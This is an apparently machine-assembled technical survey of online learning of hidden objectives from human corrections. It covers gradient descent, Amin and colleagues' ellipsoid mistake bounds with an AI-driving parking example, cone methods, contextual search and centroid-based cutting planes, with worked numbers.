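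The bound of 2√T is the same as for the preference perceptron because the two algorithms recommend the same actions, provided that they break ties in the same way. Starting from zero with η = 1/(2√T), gradient descent never leaves the unit ball during the T rounds, so Π has no effect. Gradient descent's estimate is therefore always η times the perceptron's, and multiplying an estimate by a positive number does not change the recommendations.

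### Three rounds with two attributes

The trainee from the earlier example starts with weights of 0.8 for effectiveness and 0.6 for mildness, while the senior doctor's weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The step size is 0.2, about what the formula gives for six rounds. Each menu has two drugs.

| Round | Estimate | Recommendation | Correction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.60) | A = (0.9, 0.1) | B = (0.3, 0.7) | 0.12 |
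| 2 | (0.68, 0.72) | C = (0.8, 0.2) | D = (0.2, 0.7) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.82) | D = (0.2, 0.7) | E = (0.9, 0.2) | 0.02 |

In round 1, g_1 = A − B = (0.6, −0.6), so the trainee subtracts 0.12 from the first weight and adds 0.12 to the second. (Multiplicative weights would multiply the entries of the rescaled estimate (0.571, 0.429) by 0.88 and 1.12 if K = 1, and arrive at about (0.512, 0.488).) The second step overshoots slightly, so the trainee now overrates mildness. The third correction pushes the estimate back to (0.70, 0.72), whose length is just over 1, so Π shortens it to about (0.697, 0.717).

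This last step moved the estimate further from w*, increasing the distance from 0.045 to 0.128. If C and D appeared on a menu again, the trainee would repeat the mistake of round 2. The three corrections together imply that mildness counts between 1.2 and 1.4 times as much as effectiveness. The true ratio is 1.33, but the trainee's new estimate puts it at 1.03, which the second correction had already ruled out.

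### Simulated customers

Bärmann and colleagues call the computational results in their 2017 paper preliminary. The longer version includes tests on travel times in a road network and on delivery routes, and a detailed study of simulated customers. In the customer study, a shop tries to learn how much its customers value 50 goods. Bärmann and colleagues generated 50 random instances, each with 500 customers who share the same hidden values but face different prices and budgets. Each customer buys the most valuable basket they can afford and can take any fraction of a good, up to one unit. The prices follow the values closely, which makes the choices less obvious.

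They compared both algorithms with a learner that uses linear programming to refit its objective to all past purchases. The table shows the average loss per round up to that point. The values of the goods add up to one, so a loss of 0.06 is 6 per cent of the value of a basket containing every good.

| Method | 5 rounds | 50 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 0.06 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
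| Gradient descent | 0.06 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Refitting | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

About half of the refitting learner's total loss came in the first 50 rounds.

Indivisible goods did not make learning noticeably harder. In a single run with 1,000 goods and 1,000 customers, the average loss of both algorithms was about 0.01 after 100 rounds and lower at the end. But the estimates did not converge to the true values. For multiplicative weights, the sum of the absolute errors in the weights levelled off at about 0.1, although the recommendations were almost as good as the customers' own choices.

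Bärmann and colleagues also stopped the corrections after round 100 to test the learner without them. The last estimate from multiplicative weights still gave good recommendations for the remaining 900 customers, while the average of the first 100 estimates did much worse. This result does not follow from the √T bound, which applies to the whole sequence of estimates, not to any one of them.

All these menus were random, so the experiments do not test the methods against an adversary. Bärmann and colleagues give an example with two attributes in which the refitting learner loses 1 in every round. The agent cares only about the second attribute and always chooses (0, 1). The alternative is (1, 0) in the first round, then (1.5, 0), (1.75, 0) and so on. The learner can always pick an objective under which (0, 1) ties with the previous alternative. This objective fits every past choice, but it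 ranks the new, slightly larger alternative first. The gradient methods' √T guarantee still holds on such menus.

### Why the total loss keeps growing

A bound of order √T still lets the total loss grow without limit. The perceptron's total loss can grow this fast even with only two attributes, so a better proof could not lower the order of the bound.

Suppose w* has length one and an adversary makes each menu two opposite unit vectors, u and −u, almost at right angles to the current estimate but tilted so that the learner prefers the worse one. Each correction then adds a vector of length 2 at nearly a right angle to the estimate, so after T rounds the estimate has length about 2√T. Every step turns the estimate towards w*, and it soon swings back and forth across w* by smaller and smaller angles. As in the perceptron's proof, the total loss is ⟨w*, ŵ_{T+1}⟩, which is close to the estimate's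 length of about 2√T once the estimate points almost in the direction of w*.

A learner that kept track of which directions were still possible would do far better. With two attributes, it could bisect the remaining interval of angles and keep its total loss below 8 on any sequence of menus.

The perceptron loses so much more because each step turns its estimate by about 1/√t radians, even when past corrections have already determined the direction of w* far more precisely. Gradient descent has the same defect, because its step size depends on the number of rounds but not on how precisely w* is already known along the direction of the step.

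Forgetting is useful if the agent's objective changes over time, because old corrections may then be misleading and there may be no single objective that fits all the corrections. Bärmann and colleagues show that gradient descent with a fixed step size still has regret of order √T if w* moves by a bounded total distance during the run.

For a fixed w*, regret of order √T is unnecessarily high. Sakaue and colleagues point out that this order is optimal for online linear optimization in general, where the losses can be unrelated. In the inverse problem, a single vector w* explains every correction, and later Newton-type methods use this by taking smaller steps in directions they have already explored. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) prove in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* that, even without this change, regret stays finite on easier menus, where a fixed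 gap in value separates the best action from the others.

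## Bounding how often a learner surprises a human, 2017

Regret of order √T allows about √T/ε rounds that each lose more than ε, so noticeable mistakes may continue for as long as the learner runs. In 2017, Amin and colleagues proved a limit on the number of these ε-mistakes that does not depend on T. Their learner also needs the agent to judge in every round whether the loss exceeds ε.

### One set of values, many tasks

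Amin and colleagues were motivated by AI safety. They start from the problem that detailed goals for an AI system are tedious and expensive to write, while abstract goals allow behaviour that the user would not want. They propose letting the system learn what the user wants from the user's behaviour.

The reward in each task has two parts. The task reward r_t describes the job at hand, such as parallel parking, and the learner knows it. The hidden objective w* covers what the human cares about in every task, such as staying healthy and not breaking the law. In one of the paper's examples, an AI driver parks successfully but boxes in the neighbouring cars. The human, who is the agent here, always acts optimally for w* + r_t.

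Parking takes several steps, so the learner recommends a policy, which is a rule that picks a move in every state of the world. To turn a policy into a vector of attributes, Amin and colleagues compute how much time it spends in each state. If s_1, s_2, … are the states it passes through after the start, its occupancy of state s is

η(s) = (1 − γ)(P(s_1 = s) + γP(s_2 = s) + γ²P(s_3 = s) + …),

where the discount factor γ, below 1, gives later steps less weight. The occupancies of all states add up to one. The policy's value, scaled by 1 − γ, is the inner product ⟨w* + r_t, η⟩.

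Suppose γ = 0.9 and a car can either park immediately and block a neighbour, or drive for one more step and park without blocking anyone. The task reward is 1 for being parked and 0 for being on the road. The agent's hidden objective assigns −0.5 to blocking someone and 0 to the other two states.

| Policy | On the road | Parked, blocking | Parked, clear | Value by task reward | Value to the agent |
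|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Drive on, then park | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A learner that knows only the task reward parks at once and loses 0.4 by the agent's standard.

Planning is now a choice among actions, with one action for each policy and one attribute for each state. With 100 states and four possible moves in each, there are about 10⁶⁰ policies that always make the same move in the same state. Standard planning methods find the best one without listing them all, and the bound on mistakes does not depend on how many there are.

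Because the task reward is known, the length of w* also matters. In the usual protocol, doubling w* leaves every choice unchanged. Here, an agent who assigned only −0.05 to blocking would park at once, because avoiding blocking would reduce the task reward by 0.1. The learner can therefore infer from choices how strongly the agent cares as well as the direction of w*. It still cannot infer a constant added to every state's reward, so Amin and colleagues set the reward of one reference state to zero. The dimension d is then the number of states minus one, or the number of features if the reward is linear in a few features of each state.

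Each weight in w* lies between −1 and 1, so w* can have length up to √d, and the absolute values of an action's attributes sum to at most one. This scaling differs from unit-ball scaling.

### When the learner chooses the tasks

If the learner can design the tasks, it can find every weight in w* to within ε after about log₂(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are.

In each task, the agent starts in a random state other than the reference state. It can stay there permanently or move to the reference state, where it must remain and the reward is zero. The agent stays in state s if w*(s) + r_t(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Its policy covers all the states, so a single demonstration shows whether each w*(s) is above or below a threshold −r_t(s) that the learner has chosen. The learner sets each threshold at the midpoint of that weight's remaining possible range, so every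 demonstration halves all the ranges.

Suppose two states have weights 0.3 and −0.6. With thresholds of zero, the agent stays in the first state and leaves the second. With thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5, it leaves both, and with thresholds of 0.25 and −0.75, it stays in both. The first weight must then lie between 0.25 and 0.5 and the second between −0.75 and −0.5, so using the midpoints as estimates gives an error of at most 0.125 for each weight. Seven demonstrations bring this error below 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

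An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reached a similar result without task rewards. Its learner can change only how moves lead from state to state. The learner first finds the best and worst states through a knockout tournament in which the agent chooses between paired states. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in a state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds by bisection. This takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments and recovers the rewards up to an added constant and a positive factor. Amin and Singh call this remaining ambiguity "representational" because it never affects behaviour, and use "experimental" for ambiguity that further experiments can remove.

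They also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many methods that used a single maze misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average, so they let the learner choose a series of mazes.

Research on chosen tasks has since moved to agents whose behaviour is partly random. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed list of environments. It tries each in turn until its estimate is reliable, then picks whichever it expects to reveal the most about the reward. After n rounds, planning with the estimated reward loses at most on the order of 1/n in any listed environment, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is much slower than halving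 the error each round, but the agent's choices are noisy and the learner cannot design environments freely. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared against.

### When nature chooses the tasks

A system that works for someone usually can't choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues let an adversary choose both the environment and the task reward. In each round, the learner proposes a policy and the agent examines it. If the loss is at most ε, the agent reveals nothing. Otherwise the agent demonstrates the best policy, and the round counts as a mistake.

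The learner keeps an ellipsoid that always contains w* and uses its centre ŵ as the estimate. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d, the smallest ball that contains every vector with entries between −1 and 1. Each round runs as follows.

1. The learner recommends the action x̂_t that scores highest under ŵ + r_t.
2. If the agent is satisfied, the ellipsoid stays as it is.
3. If the agent reveals a better action x_t, the learner sets δ = x_t − x̂_t and cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre, keeping the half where ⟨w − ŵ, δ⟩ ≥ 0.
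4. The smallest ellipsoid around that half replaces the old one.

The task reward cancels out of the half-space inequality, which gives ⟨w* − ŵ, δ⟩ > ε after every mistake. The half that the learner keeps therefore contains w*.

The last step needs only a short formula. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, write it out for a version in which the reward also depends on a known context, such as a patient's age. If the ellipsoid consists of all w with (w − ŵ)ᵀQ⁻¹(w − ŵ) ≤ 1, the new centre and matrix are

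ŵ′ = ŵ + Qδ / ((d + 1)√(δᵀQδ)),

Q′ = d²/(d² − 1) · (Q − 2/(d + 1) · QδδᵀQ/(δᵀQδ)).

The matrix Q represents how uncertain the learner still is in each direction, and the estimate moves less along directions that earlier cuts have narrowed. If d = 2 and the ellipsoid is a disc of radius 1, a cut moves the centre by 1/3. The new ellipse extends 0.67 from its centre along δ and 1.15 perpendicular to it.

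### Counting mistakes by volume

Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes by showing that every mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, and that this volume cannot fall below a certain level.

A standard result from linear programming is that the smallest ellipsoid containing half of an ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the whole ellipsoid. For d = 10, each mistake therefore removes at least 4.4 per cent of the volume.

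The lower limit comes from the tolerance ε. Any vector w that a cut removes has ⟨w − ŵ, δ⟩ < 0, while ⟨w* − ŵ, δ⟩ > ε, so ⟨w* − w, δ⟩ > ε. The absolute values of the entries of δ add up to at most 2, so w differs from w* by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. Every vector in the initial cube that is within ε/2 of w* in every weight therefore survives all the cuts. These vectors include a ball of radius ε/4, even if w* is in a corner of the cube.

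The volume can thus shrink from that of a ball of radius √d to that of a ball of radius ε/4, which is a factor of (4√d/ε)^d. After M mistakes,

M/(2(d + 1)) ≤ d ln(4√d/ε), so M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows about 1,065 mistakes over an endless run. Making the tolerance ε ten times smaller adds only about 507, because ε appears inside the logarithm. The number of attributes, d, matters much more. Raising it to 100 with ε still at 0.1 raises the bound to about 121,000. Under unit-ball scaling, the same proof starts from a ball of radius 1 and gives 2d(d + 1) ln(4/ε), or about 812 mistakes for d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

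The bound limits the number of mistakes, but not when they happen or how bad they are. A loss just above ε and a disastrous loss each count as one mistake, and either could come after a million satisfactory rounds.

The mistake bound gives a regret bound if the agent can judge very small losses. Suppose there are no task rewards and the agent objects whenever the loss exceeds 1/T. The rounds without an objection then lose at most 1 in total, and each mistake loses at most 2 under unit-ball scaling. Regret is therefore of order d² log T, far below √T for long runs.

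Much of the factor d² comes from the ellipsoids. Each cut discards half the volume, but with ten attributes, the new ellipsoid enclosing the remaining half is still about 95 per cent as large as the old one. Gollapudi and colleagues later reduced the dependence on d by cutting through the centroid of a convex set, which always removes at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its volume.

Amin and colleagues' paper contains no experiments, though one of its peer reviewers asked for some. Belogolovsky and colleagues later tested the ellipsoid method in a driving simulation where the context set the priorities. For instance, an ambulance should go fast and may leave the road, while a bus should stay on it. The ellipsoid method and two descent methods all learned to drive as well as the expert. The descent methods needed fewer demonstrations, even though their bounds grow like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε),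 but they had the advantage of reusing all earlier demonstrations at every update, while the ellipsoid method used each one once.

### How many mistakes are unavoidable

The number of demonstrations does not depend on d when the learner designs the tasks, but some dependence on d is unavoidable when nature chooses them. Amin and colleagues prove that every learner, even a randomized one, makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

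In the construction, each weight in w* is a random number between −1 and 1. Every menu has two actions. One is the zero vector, which is worth nothing, and the other is one unit of a single attribute j, worth w*_j + r_t,j. The adversary picks the task reward so that the possible values of this sum are centred on zero. As in the earlier bisection example, any recommendation is then wrong with probability one half. As long as the range of the sum is wide compared with ε, the loss exceeds ε at least a quarter of the time.

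The agent's response roughly halves the range for attribute j and leaves the other attributes unchanged. The adversary goes through all d attributes, recentres the ranges and starts again. The learner makes at least d/4 mistakes per pass on average, and the adversary can repeat this for about log₂(1/ε) passes. The exact number of passes is slightly smaller, because a satisfied agent may still have a loss below ε, so its silence does not show which action was better. With d = 10 and ε = 0.001, the construction forces at least 20 mistakes on average, while the ellipsoid bound allows 2,078.

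A learner that designs its own tasks avoids this because it tests all d attributes in one demonstration. When nature chooses the tasks, the two bounds differ by a factor of d, ignoring logarithms of d. Dewasurendra's 2026 bound, of order d log(1/ε), requires no judgement from the agent.

### Few mistakes without knowing the objective

A learner can stop making mistakes and still have a poor estimate of w*, for example because the same task keeps recurring. But Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could cause another ε-mistake, even with the worst tie-breaking, then every weight in the learner's estimate is within ε of the true one.

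To see why, suppose the estimate of weight j were off by more than ε. Nature could set the task reward to −ŵ, making every action worth zero under ŵ + r_t. To the agent, an action consisting of one unit of attribute j would be worth w*_j − ŵ_j, which differs from zero by more than ε. If the menu contained only this action and the zero vector, the learner would see a tie and could pick the worse one, losing more than ε. This condition concerns all possible tasks, so a long run without mistakes does not establish it.

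A learner that can set the task rewards can run this test itself, even in an environment it cannot change. Each time, it cancels its own estimate and waits to see whether the agent objects. Amin and colleagues show that, if the ties break in a suitable way, on the order of d² log(d/ε) such tasks bring every weight to within

ε√((K − 1)/2)/spread(X).

Here K is the number of actions, and spread(X) is a singular value that measures how much the actions differ along the direction where they differ least. If all actions have the same amount of some attribute, the spread is zero and the learner can never find that attribute's weight. The factor √K would make the bound useless for 10⁶⁰ policies, but the learner may apply it to a small, varied subset.

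Identification matters in practice because the agent could stop checking the learner's proposals once the learner's estimate of w* is close enough.

### What the human has to judge

So far, the agent has examined whole policies and revealed the full occupancy vector of the best one. In practice, a person sees the learner act once and can demonstrate once. Luck affects the result of a single attempt, so the person cannot tell from it whether the policy was good.

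Amin and colleagues therefore let the agent judge individual moves. A move is a mistake if making it and then acting optimally would lower the value by more than ε compared with acting optimally from the start. The agent then takes over from the state where the mistake happened, because a demonstration from the beginning of the task might never reach that state and so might not contain the relevant information. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each demonstration lasts 48 steps.

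A single demonstration is too noisy for a safe cut, so the learner averages a batch of them before each cut. The sampling error must be smaller than ε and shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size, so each batch needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. This raises the total number of mistakes to the order of d²/ε², a hundredfold increase when ε = 0.1. Both estimates ignore logarithmic factors.

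A reviewer of Amin and colleagues' paper asked whether judging moves is stricter than judging policies. It is, because a bad move in a state the policy rarely reaches counts as a mistake even if it hardly affects the policy's value from the start.

In both versions, the agent only has to answer yes or no. Amin and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable demand, and that a loss the human fails to notice should arguably not count as a mistake. The bound then covers only losses the human notices. Answering correctly can be hard, because it requires comparing the learner's policy with the best one available. Belogolovsky and colleagues object that the method needs constant monitoring by an expert. They left the method out of their experiments on treating sepsis because hospitals have plenty of records of past treatment but may have no way to evaluate new policies on patients.

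The proof depends on this answer. If the agent revealed the best action in every round, as in the usual protocol, the learner could cut the ellipsoid whenever its recommendation was different. These cuts would never remove w*, but a cut after a tiny loss could pass arbitrarily close to it. The volume would then have no lower limit, and the argument would no longer bound the number of ε-mistakes.

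## Cutting-plane methods and logarithmic regret, 2021

The ellipsoid argument of 2017 requires the agent to report whether each loss exceeds ε, because otherwise the learner may cut arbitrarily close to w*. In 2021, two groups removed this requirement and reduced the growth of regret from √T to log T. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Online Learning from Optimal Actions*, announced the first logarithmic bound, of order d⁴ log T. Their learner determines which corrections it can safely ignore. Gollapudi and colleagues changed the volume that each cut has to shrink and obtained a bound of order d log T.

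### Cones with the estimate in the middle

Besbes and colleagues take the narrowest cone around all the objectives still possible and call its axis the circumcentre. They prove that for a single round, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee, in terms of the cone's angle, than using the circumcentre. Over many rounds, this rule can fail badly, because the circumcentre may lie on the edge of the set of possible objectives.

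Their remedy is to replace the set with a larger and more regular one, an ellipsoidal cone, whose cross-section is an ellipsoid. If the first coordinate runs along the axis and u stands for the other d − 1 coordinates of w, the cone consists of all w with

w₁ ≥ 0 and uᵀW⁻¹u ≤ w₁².

The positive definite matrix W sets the shape of the cone's cross-section, and the cone's half-angle is arctan √λ, where λ is W's largest eigenvalue. The learner uses the cone's axis as its estimate. Since the axis is always in the middle of the cone, the adversary can no longer cause large losses without revealing information. Besbes and colleagues call this "inverse exploration" because the learner never experiments and the adversary has to supply the information.

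After a wrong recommendation, the learner cuts the cross-section in half and encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, as in the 2017 method but with one dimension fewer. The new cone's axis does not generally pass through the centre of this ellipsoid, so the learner computes the axis from an eigenvalue decomposition. Each update shrinks the product of W's eigenvalues by a factor of at least e^(1/(d−1)).

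A small product does not guarantee a small loss, because the loss depends on the cone's widest angle. Each cut narrows the ellipsoid in one direction and can stretch it in the others, so many cuts in similar directions could leave a cone that is very thin but also very wide. The learner therefore skips the update whenever the cone is already narrow in the direction of the correction. Let δ = x_t − x̂_t, and let δ′ be its last d − 1 coordinates. The learner skips the update if

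δ′ᵀWδ′ ≤ ε².

(Besbes and colleagues first scale δ to length one, which makes the test slightly stricter.)

In such a round the loss is at most ε. The recommended action was the best one with the cone's axis as the objective, so the first coordinate of δ cannot be positive, and only the other coordinates can add to ⟨w*, δ⟩. Because w* lies in the cone and has length one, they add at most √(δ′ᵀWδ′).

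The learner can check this condition on its own because it involves only W and δ, so the check replaces the agent's reports used in 2017. The learner may still cut after a round with a tiny loss, but it never cuts in a direction where the cone is already narrow, so every eigenvalue stays above roughly (ε/10d)². This bounds the product of the eigenvalues from below, which limits the number of updates to the order of d² log(1/ε), ignoring factors of d inside the logarithm. With ε = d/T, the learner loses at most d in total over the rounds where it skips the update. It loses at most 1 in each of the other rounds, so regret is of order d² log(T tan α), where α is the half-angle of the initial cone.

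This requires a starting cone with a half-angle α below 90 degrees. For example, if the learner knows that no weight is negative, α is about 84 degrees for a hundred attributes, and tan α is about 10, which hardly affects the logarithm.

### Starting without a cone

A learner that knows nothing about w* has no such cone, because every direction is possible. Besbes and colleagues handle this case by having the learner work in a subspace that grows. The first wrong recommendation gives a direction δ in which w* cannot have a negative component, and the learner starts with the line along δ. When a later correction points far enough out of the current subspace, the learner adds that direction as a new dimension and starts a new cone, which happens at most d times. When a correction lies almost inside the subspace, the learner updates the cone as usual but cuts slightly off centre, so that ignoring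 the small part of the correction outside the subspace cannot remove w*.

This adds two factors of d to the bound. The learner may have to run the cone method once for each dimension, and each new cone may have a half-angle so close to 90 degrees that the logarithm of its tangent grows like d log T. Multiplying these by the d² updates of the basic method gives the bound of order d⁴ log T.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated customers who fill a basket within a budget. The first experiment used indivisible goods with non-negative values and compared the cone method with multiplicative weights and gradient descent. In the second, customers valued goods by their features and could dislike some of them, so the learner had no starting cone. Because multiplicative weights cannot handle negative weights, the only comparison was with gradient descent. Both experiments used 10 attributes over 1,000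 rounds and 25 attributes over 5,000 rounds, with 50 simulations of each. The cone methods had lower average total regret in every setting. These results are for random menus. They also don't show how well the other methods would have done with tuned step sizes, because those methods used the step sizes from their theory.

### The cutting-plane game

Besbes and colleagues attribute the factor d² in their basic bound to the loose fit of the ellipsoidal cones around the knowledge set. Gollapudi and colleagues instead keep the exact knowledge set and search it with what they describe as a low-regret cutting-plane algorithm.

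In this game, a point w* is hidden in the unit ball. In each round t, the learner queries a point p_t, and the adversary answers with a direction v_t of length one such that

⟨w* − p_t, v_t⟩ ≥ 0.

The answer shows which side of a plane w* lies on, where the plane passes through p_t and is perpendicular to v_t. The learner's loss is the left-hand side of the inequality, which is the distance from w* to that plane.

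Cutting-plane methods are a classic optimization tool, but their guarantees limit the number of queries until some plane passes close to the hidden point. Later planes may be far from the point again, so Gollapudi and colleagues instead need a limit on the sum of the distances from the point to all the planes.

A learner for the game also solves the recommendation problem. Each round runs as follows.

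1. The game's learner names a query p_t, which serves as the estimate ŵ_t.
2. The learner recommends the best action x̂_t on the menu under p_t.
3. If the agent reveals the same action, the loss is zero, and the game's learner ignores the round.
4. Otherwise, the game's learner receives the direction from x̂_t to x_t, scaled to length one, as the answer to its query.

The half-space inequality shows that this answer is always valid. It also gives

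⟨w*, x_t − x̂_t⟩ ≤ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖ ⟨w* − p_t, v_t⟩.

Under unit-ball scaling, two actions are at most 2 apart, so the regret is at most twice the total loss in the game. When the trainee proposed drug A and the senior doctor preferred B, the plane was 0.28 from w* and the drugs were 0.85 apart. The product of these distances is 0.24, twice the actual loss of 0.12.

The learner can't find out the direction first and then choose a query to suit it, because the direction depends on the query. Suppose the menu also contains drug F = (0, 0.9), which is worth 0.72 to the senior doctor, slightly less than B. With the estimate (0.8, 0.6), the trainee proposes A, and the answer "B" gives a direction proportional to (−0.6, 0.6). With the estimate (0.3, 0.95), the trainee proposes F, and the same answer gives a direction proportional to (0.3, −0.2).

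### Contextual search

A related problem, contextual search, is easier because the learner sees the direction before guessing. In each round, the learner receives a vector v_t, guesses ⟨v_t, w*⟩, and learns only whether the guess was too high or too low. Its loss is the size of the error. The problem began as a model of pricing, in which a seller sees a product's features and sets a price.

In *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions*, Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider (2020) found a learner whose total loss over infinitely many rounds is of order d log d, improving on the previous d⁴. No learner can do better than order d in their scaling. If the loss is the seller's lost revenue instead of the size of the error, their bound is of order d log log T + d log d.

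The method measures the volume of the knowledge set K_t after padding it. For a radius r, the padded set K_t + rB contains every point within r of K_t. However small K_t becomes, its padded volume is at least that of a ball of radius r. Before guessing, the learner computes the width of K_t along v_t, which is the difference between the largest and smallest values of ⟨v_t, w⟩ over w in K_t. It sets r to about the width divided by 10d, then picks the guess that divides the padded volume in half.

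Any answer shrinks the padded volume by a constant factor. For widths of about 2⁻ⁱ, this can happen at most on the order of d(log d + i) times before the volume reaches its lower limit. The learner loses at most about 2⁻ⁱ in each of these rounds. The total loss over all i is therefore at most of order d log d and does not depend on T.

In the cutting-plane game, the learner does not know the width along v_t, so it cannot choose r, and it cannot ensure that the plane halves the volume. Besbes and colleagues point out the same difference between contextual search and their setting.

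Gollapudi and colleagues observed that a contextual search method would work in the game unchanged if it estimated w* before seeing v_t and then guessed the inner product of that estimate with v_t. All the methods they knew of needed v_t first. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) has since used this kind of guess, even when some of the answers are wrong. If each answer is wrong independently with probability (1 − κ)/2, the expected total error is of order √d/κ² under unit-ball scaling, and no learner can achieve a smaller order. With 10 per cent wrong answers, 1/κ² is about 1.6, and with 40 per cent it is 25. Liu and colleagues had a bound of order d²⁵ for such answers and had asked for a polynomial-time method with a total error polynomial in d.

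### Cutting through the centroid

A theorem by Grünbaum makes up for not knowing the direction. The centroid of a convex set is the average of all its points. In the form given by Meyer, Nazarov and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Grünbaum Inequality*, the theorem states that if a plane passes through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions, each side contains at least a fraction

(d/(d + 1))ᵈ

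of the volume. This fraction is 4/9 for d = 2 and about 0.39 for d = 10, and it never falls below 1/e, or about 0.37.

A triangle is a simple example of where the number comes from. Its centroid is two thirds of the way from any corner to the opposite side, so a line through the centroid parallel to that side cuts off a smaller triangle with (2/3)² = 4/9 of the area. A triangle is a two-dimensional cone, and cones are the worst case in every dimension.

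A learner that queries the centroid therefore removes at least 37 per cent of the volume, whatever direction it receives. In the 2017 problem, where the agent reports every loss above ε, this would greatly lower the bound on ε-mistakes. Amin and colleagues state only the ellipsoid bound, but the rest of their proof also works for centroid cuts and gives the following bound.

The learner keeps the exact set of candidates, starting from the cube of vectors with entries between −1 and 1, and cuts through its centroid after each ε-mistake. As before, no cut removes a vector that is within ε/2 of w* in every weight. The remaining set thus always contains a cube with sides of length ε/2, while the initial cube has sides of length 2. After M mistakes,

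(1 − 1/e)ᴹ ≥ (ε/4)ᵈ, so M ≤ d ln(4/ε)/0.459 ≈ 2.2 d ln(4/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this allows at most 80 mistakes, compared with 1,065 for the ellipsoid method. The result is the same under unit-ball scaling, because the set shrinks from a ball of radius 1 to one of radius at least ε/4. The order d log(1/ε) matches Amin and colleagues' lower bound, so only the constant could improve.

The drawback is that the centroid becomes hard to compute, because the exact candidate set gains a new flat side with every cut. An ellipsoid update, by comparison, is a short formula. Learners can instead estimate the centroid by averaging random points from the set, which is good enough because a cut that narrowly misses the centroid still removes almost as much volume. If the plane misses by a distance s, the smaller side contains at least a fraction 1/e − 2s(d + 1)/width of the volume, where width is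 the set's width perpendicular to the plane.

### Padding the set by 1/T

Without the agent's reports, cuts after tiny losses could shrink the candidate set K_t without limit. Gollapudi and colleagues solve this by padding the set with a fixed radius of 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. Their learner queries the centroid of the padded set, K_t + (1/T)B, where B is the unit ball.

If the width of K_t along v_t is at least 50d/T, the cut shrinks the padded volume by at least 10 per cent. The reduction is smaller than Grünbaum's 37 per cent because padding the remaining set again after the cut adds back a strip of thickness 1/T on the other side of the plane. When K_t is wide enough, this strip holds only a small share of the volume.

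The padded volume starts at no more than 2ᵈ times that of the unit ball and never falls below T⁻ᵈ times it. At most about 9.5 d ln(2T) cuts can therefore come from rounds with a large width, and each of these rounds loses at most 2. In the remaining rounds, w* is within 50d/T of the plane, so the recommendation loses at most 100d/T. Over T rounds,

R_T ≤ 19 d ln(2T) + 100d,

which is of order d log T.

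The constants in this proof are loose. For ten attributes and a million rounds, the bound is about 3,750, worse than gradient descent's bound of 2,000. For a hundred million rounds, it is only about 4,600, while gradient descent's is 20,000. The learner also has to know T in advance to choose the padding.

### A finite but enormous bound

The log T factor appears because the learner tracks the volume at the single scale 1/T. To remove it, the learner would have to make progress at whichever scale matches the width, as in contextual search, but without knowing the width. Querying the centroid of K_t itself does not obviously achieve this, since padding can move the centroid. For example, a triangle one unit long with an extremely short base has its centroid two thirds of the way from the tip to the base. Padding it by a radius much larger than the base but much smaller than 1 turns it into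 a strip of nearly even width and moves its centroid close to the middle.

Gollapudi and colleagues found a query that guarantees some progress at every scale. By John's theorem, every convex body K contains an ellipsoid E that covers K when enlarged by a factor of d about its centre. The learner queries the centre of E. Any plane through the centre cuts E in half, and E has at least 1/dᵈ of the volume of K, so each side of the plane contains at least 1/(2dᵈ) of the volume of K. The same lower bound holds for the padded sets at every radius r.

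The rest of the proof follows the one for contextual search, but each round makes much less progress. The learner's query does not depend on r, which is used only in the analysis. If r is about the width divided by 100dᵈ⁺¹, each cut shrinks the padded volume by a factor of 1 − 1/(20dᵈ). At most 20dᵈ⁺¹ log(2/r) rounds can have a given r, and each has loss at most 200dᵈ⁺¹r. Summing over r = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a total loss of order d^(2(d+1)), or exp(O(d log d)).

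This bound does not depend on the number of rounds and requires no assumptions about the menus beyond their size, but it has no practical value. With ten attributes it is about 10²², ignoring constants, so the trivial bound of 2 per round is lower for any run of realistic length.

The method's regret may be far lower than its bound. Gollapudi and colleagues had no lower bound showing that the regret can be large, and they left open whether it is polynomial in d. They proved the same exponential bound for the learner that queries the centroid of K_t, and left the same question open there. In February 2026, Oki and Sakaue still described a finite bound polynomial in d as an open question for general menus. Other algorithms achieved such a bound later that year.

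### Offering a list

Gollapudi and colleagues studied a learner that recommends a list of actions, as a map service does when it shows several routes. The learner's loss is only the difference in value between the agent's best action and the best action on the list. The agent still reveals its best action among all those available, not just those on the list.

With a list, the learner can try many scales in one round. As the padding radius r grows from zero to infinity, the centroid of K_t + rB traces a curve inside K_t, which Gollapudi and colleagues call the curvature path. Each point on it is the right query for one scale. Each coordinate of the path is a ratio of two polynomials in r of degree at most d, so it changes direction fewer than 2d times. This limits the path's length, which is at most 4d³ after a change of coordinates that makes K_t roughly round. About 200d⁴ evenly spaced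 points then approximate the whole path, and the learner puts the best action under each of these points on the list.

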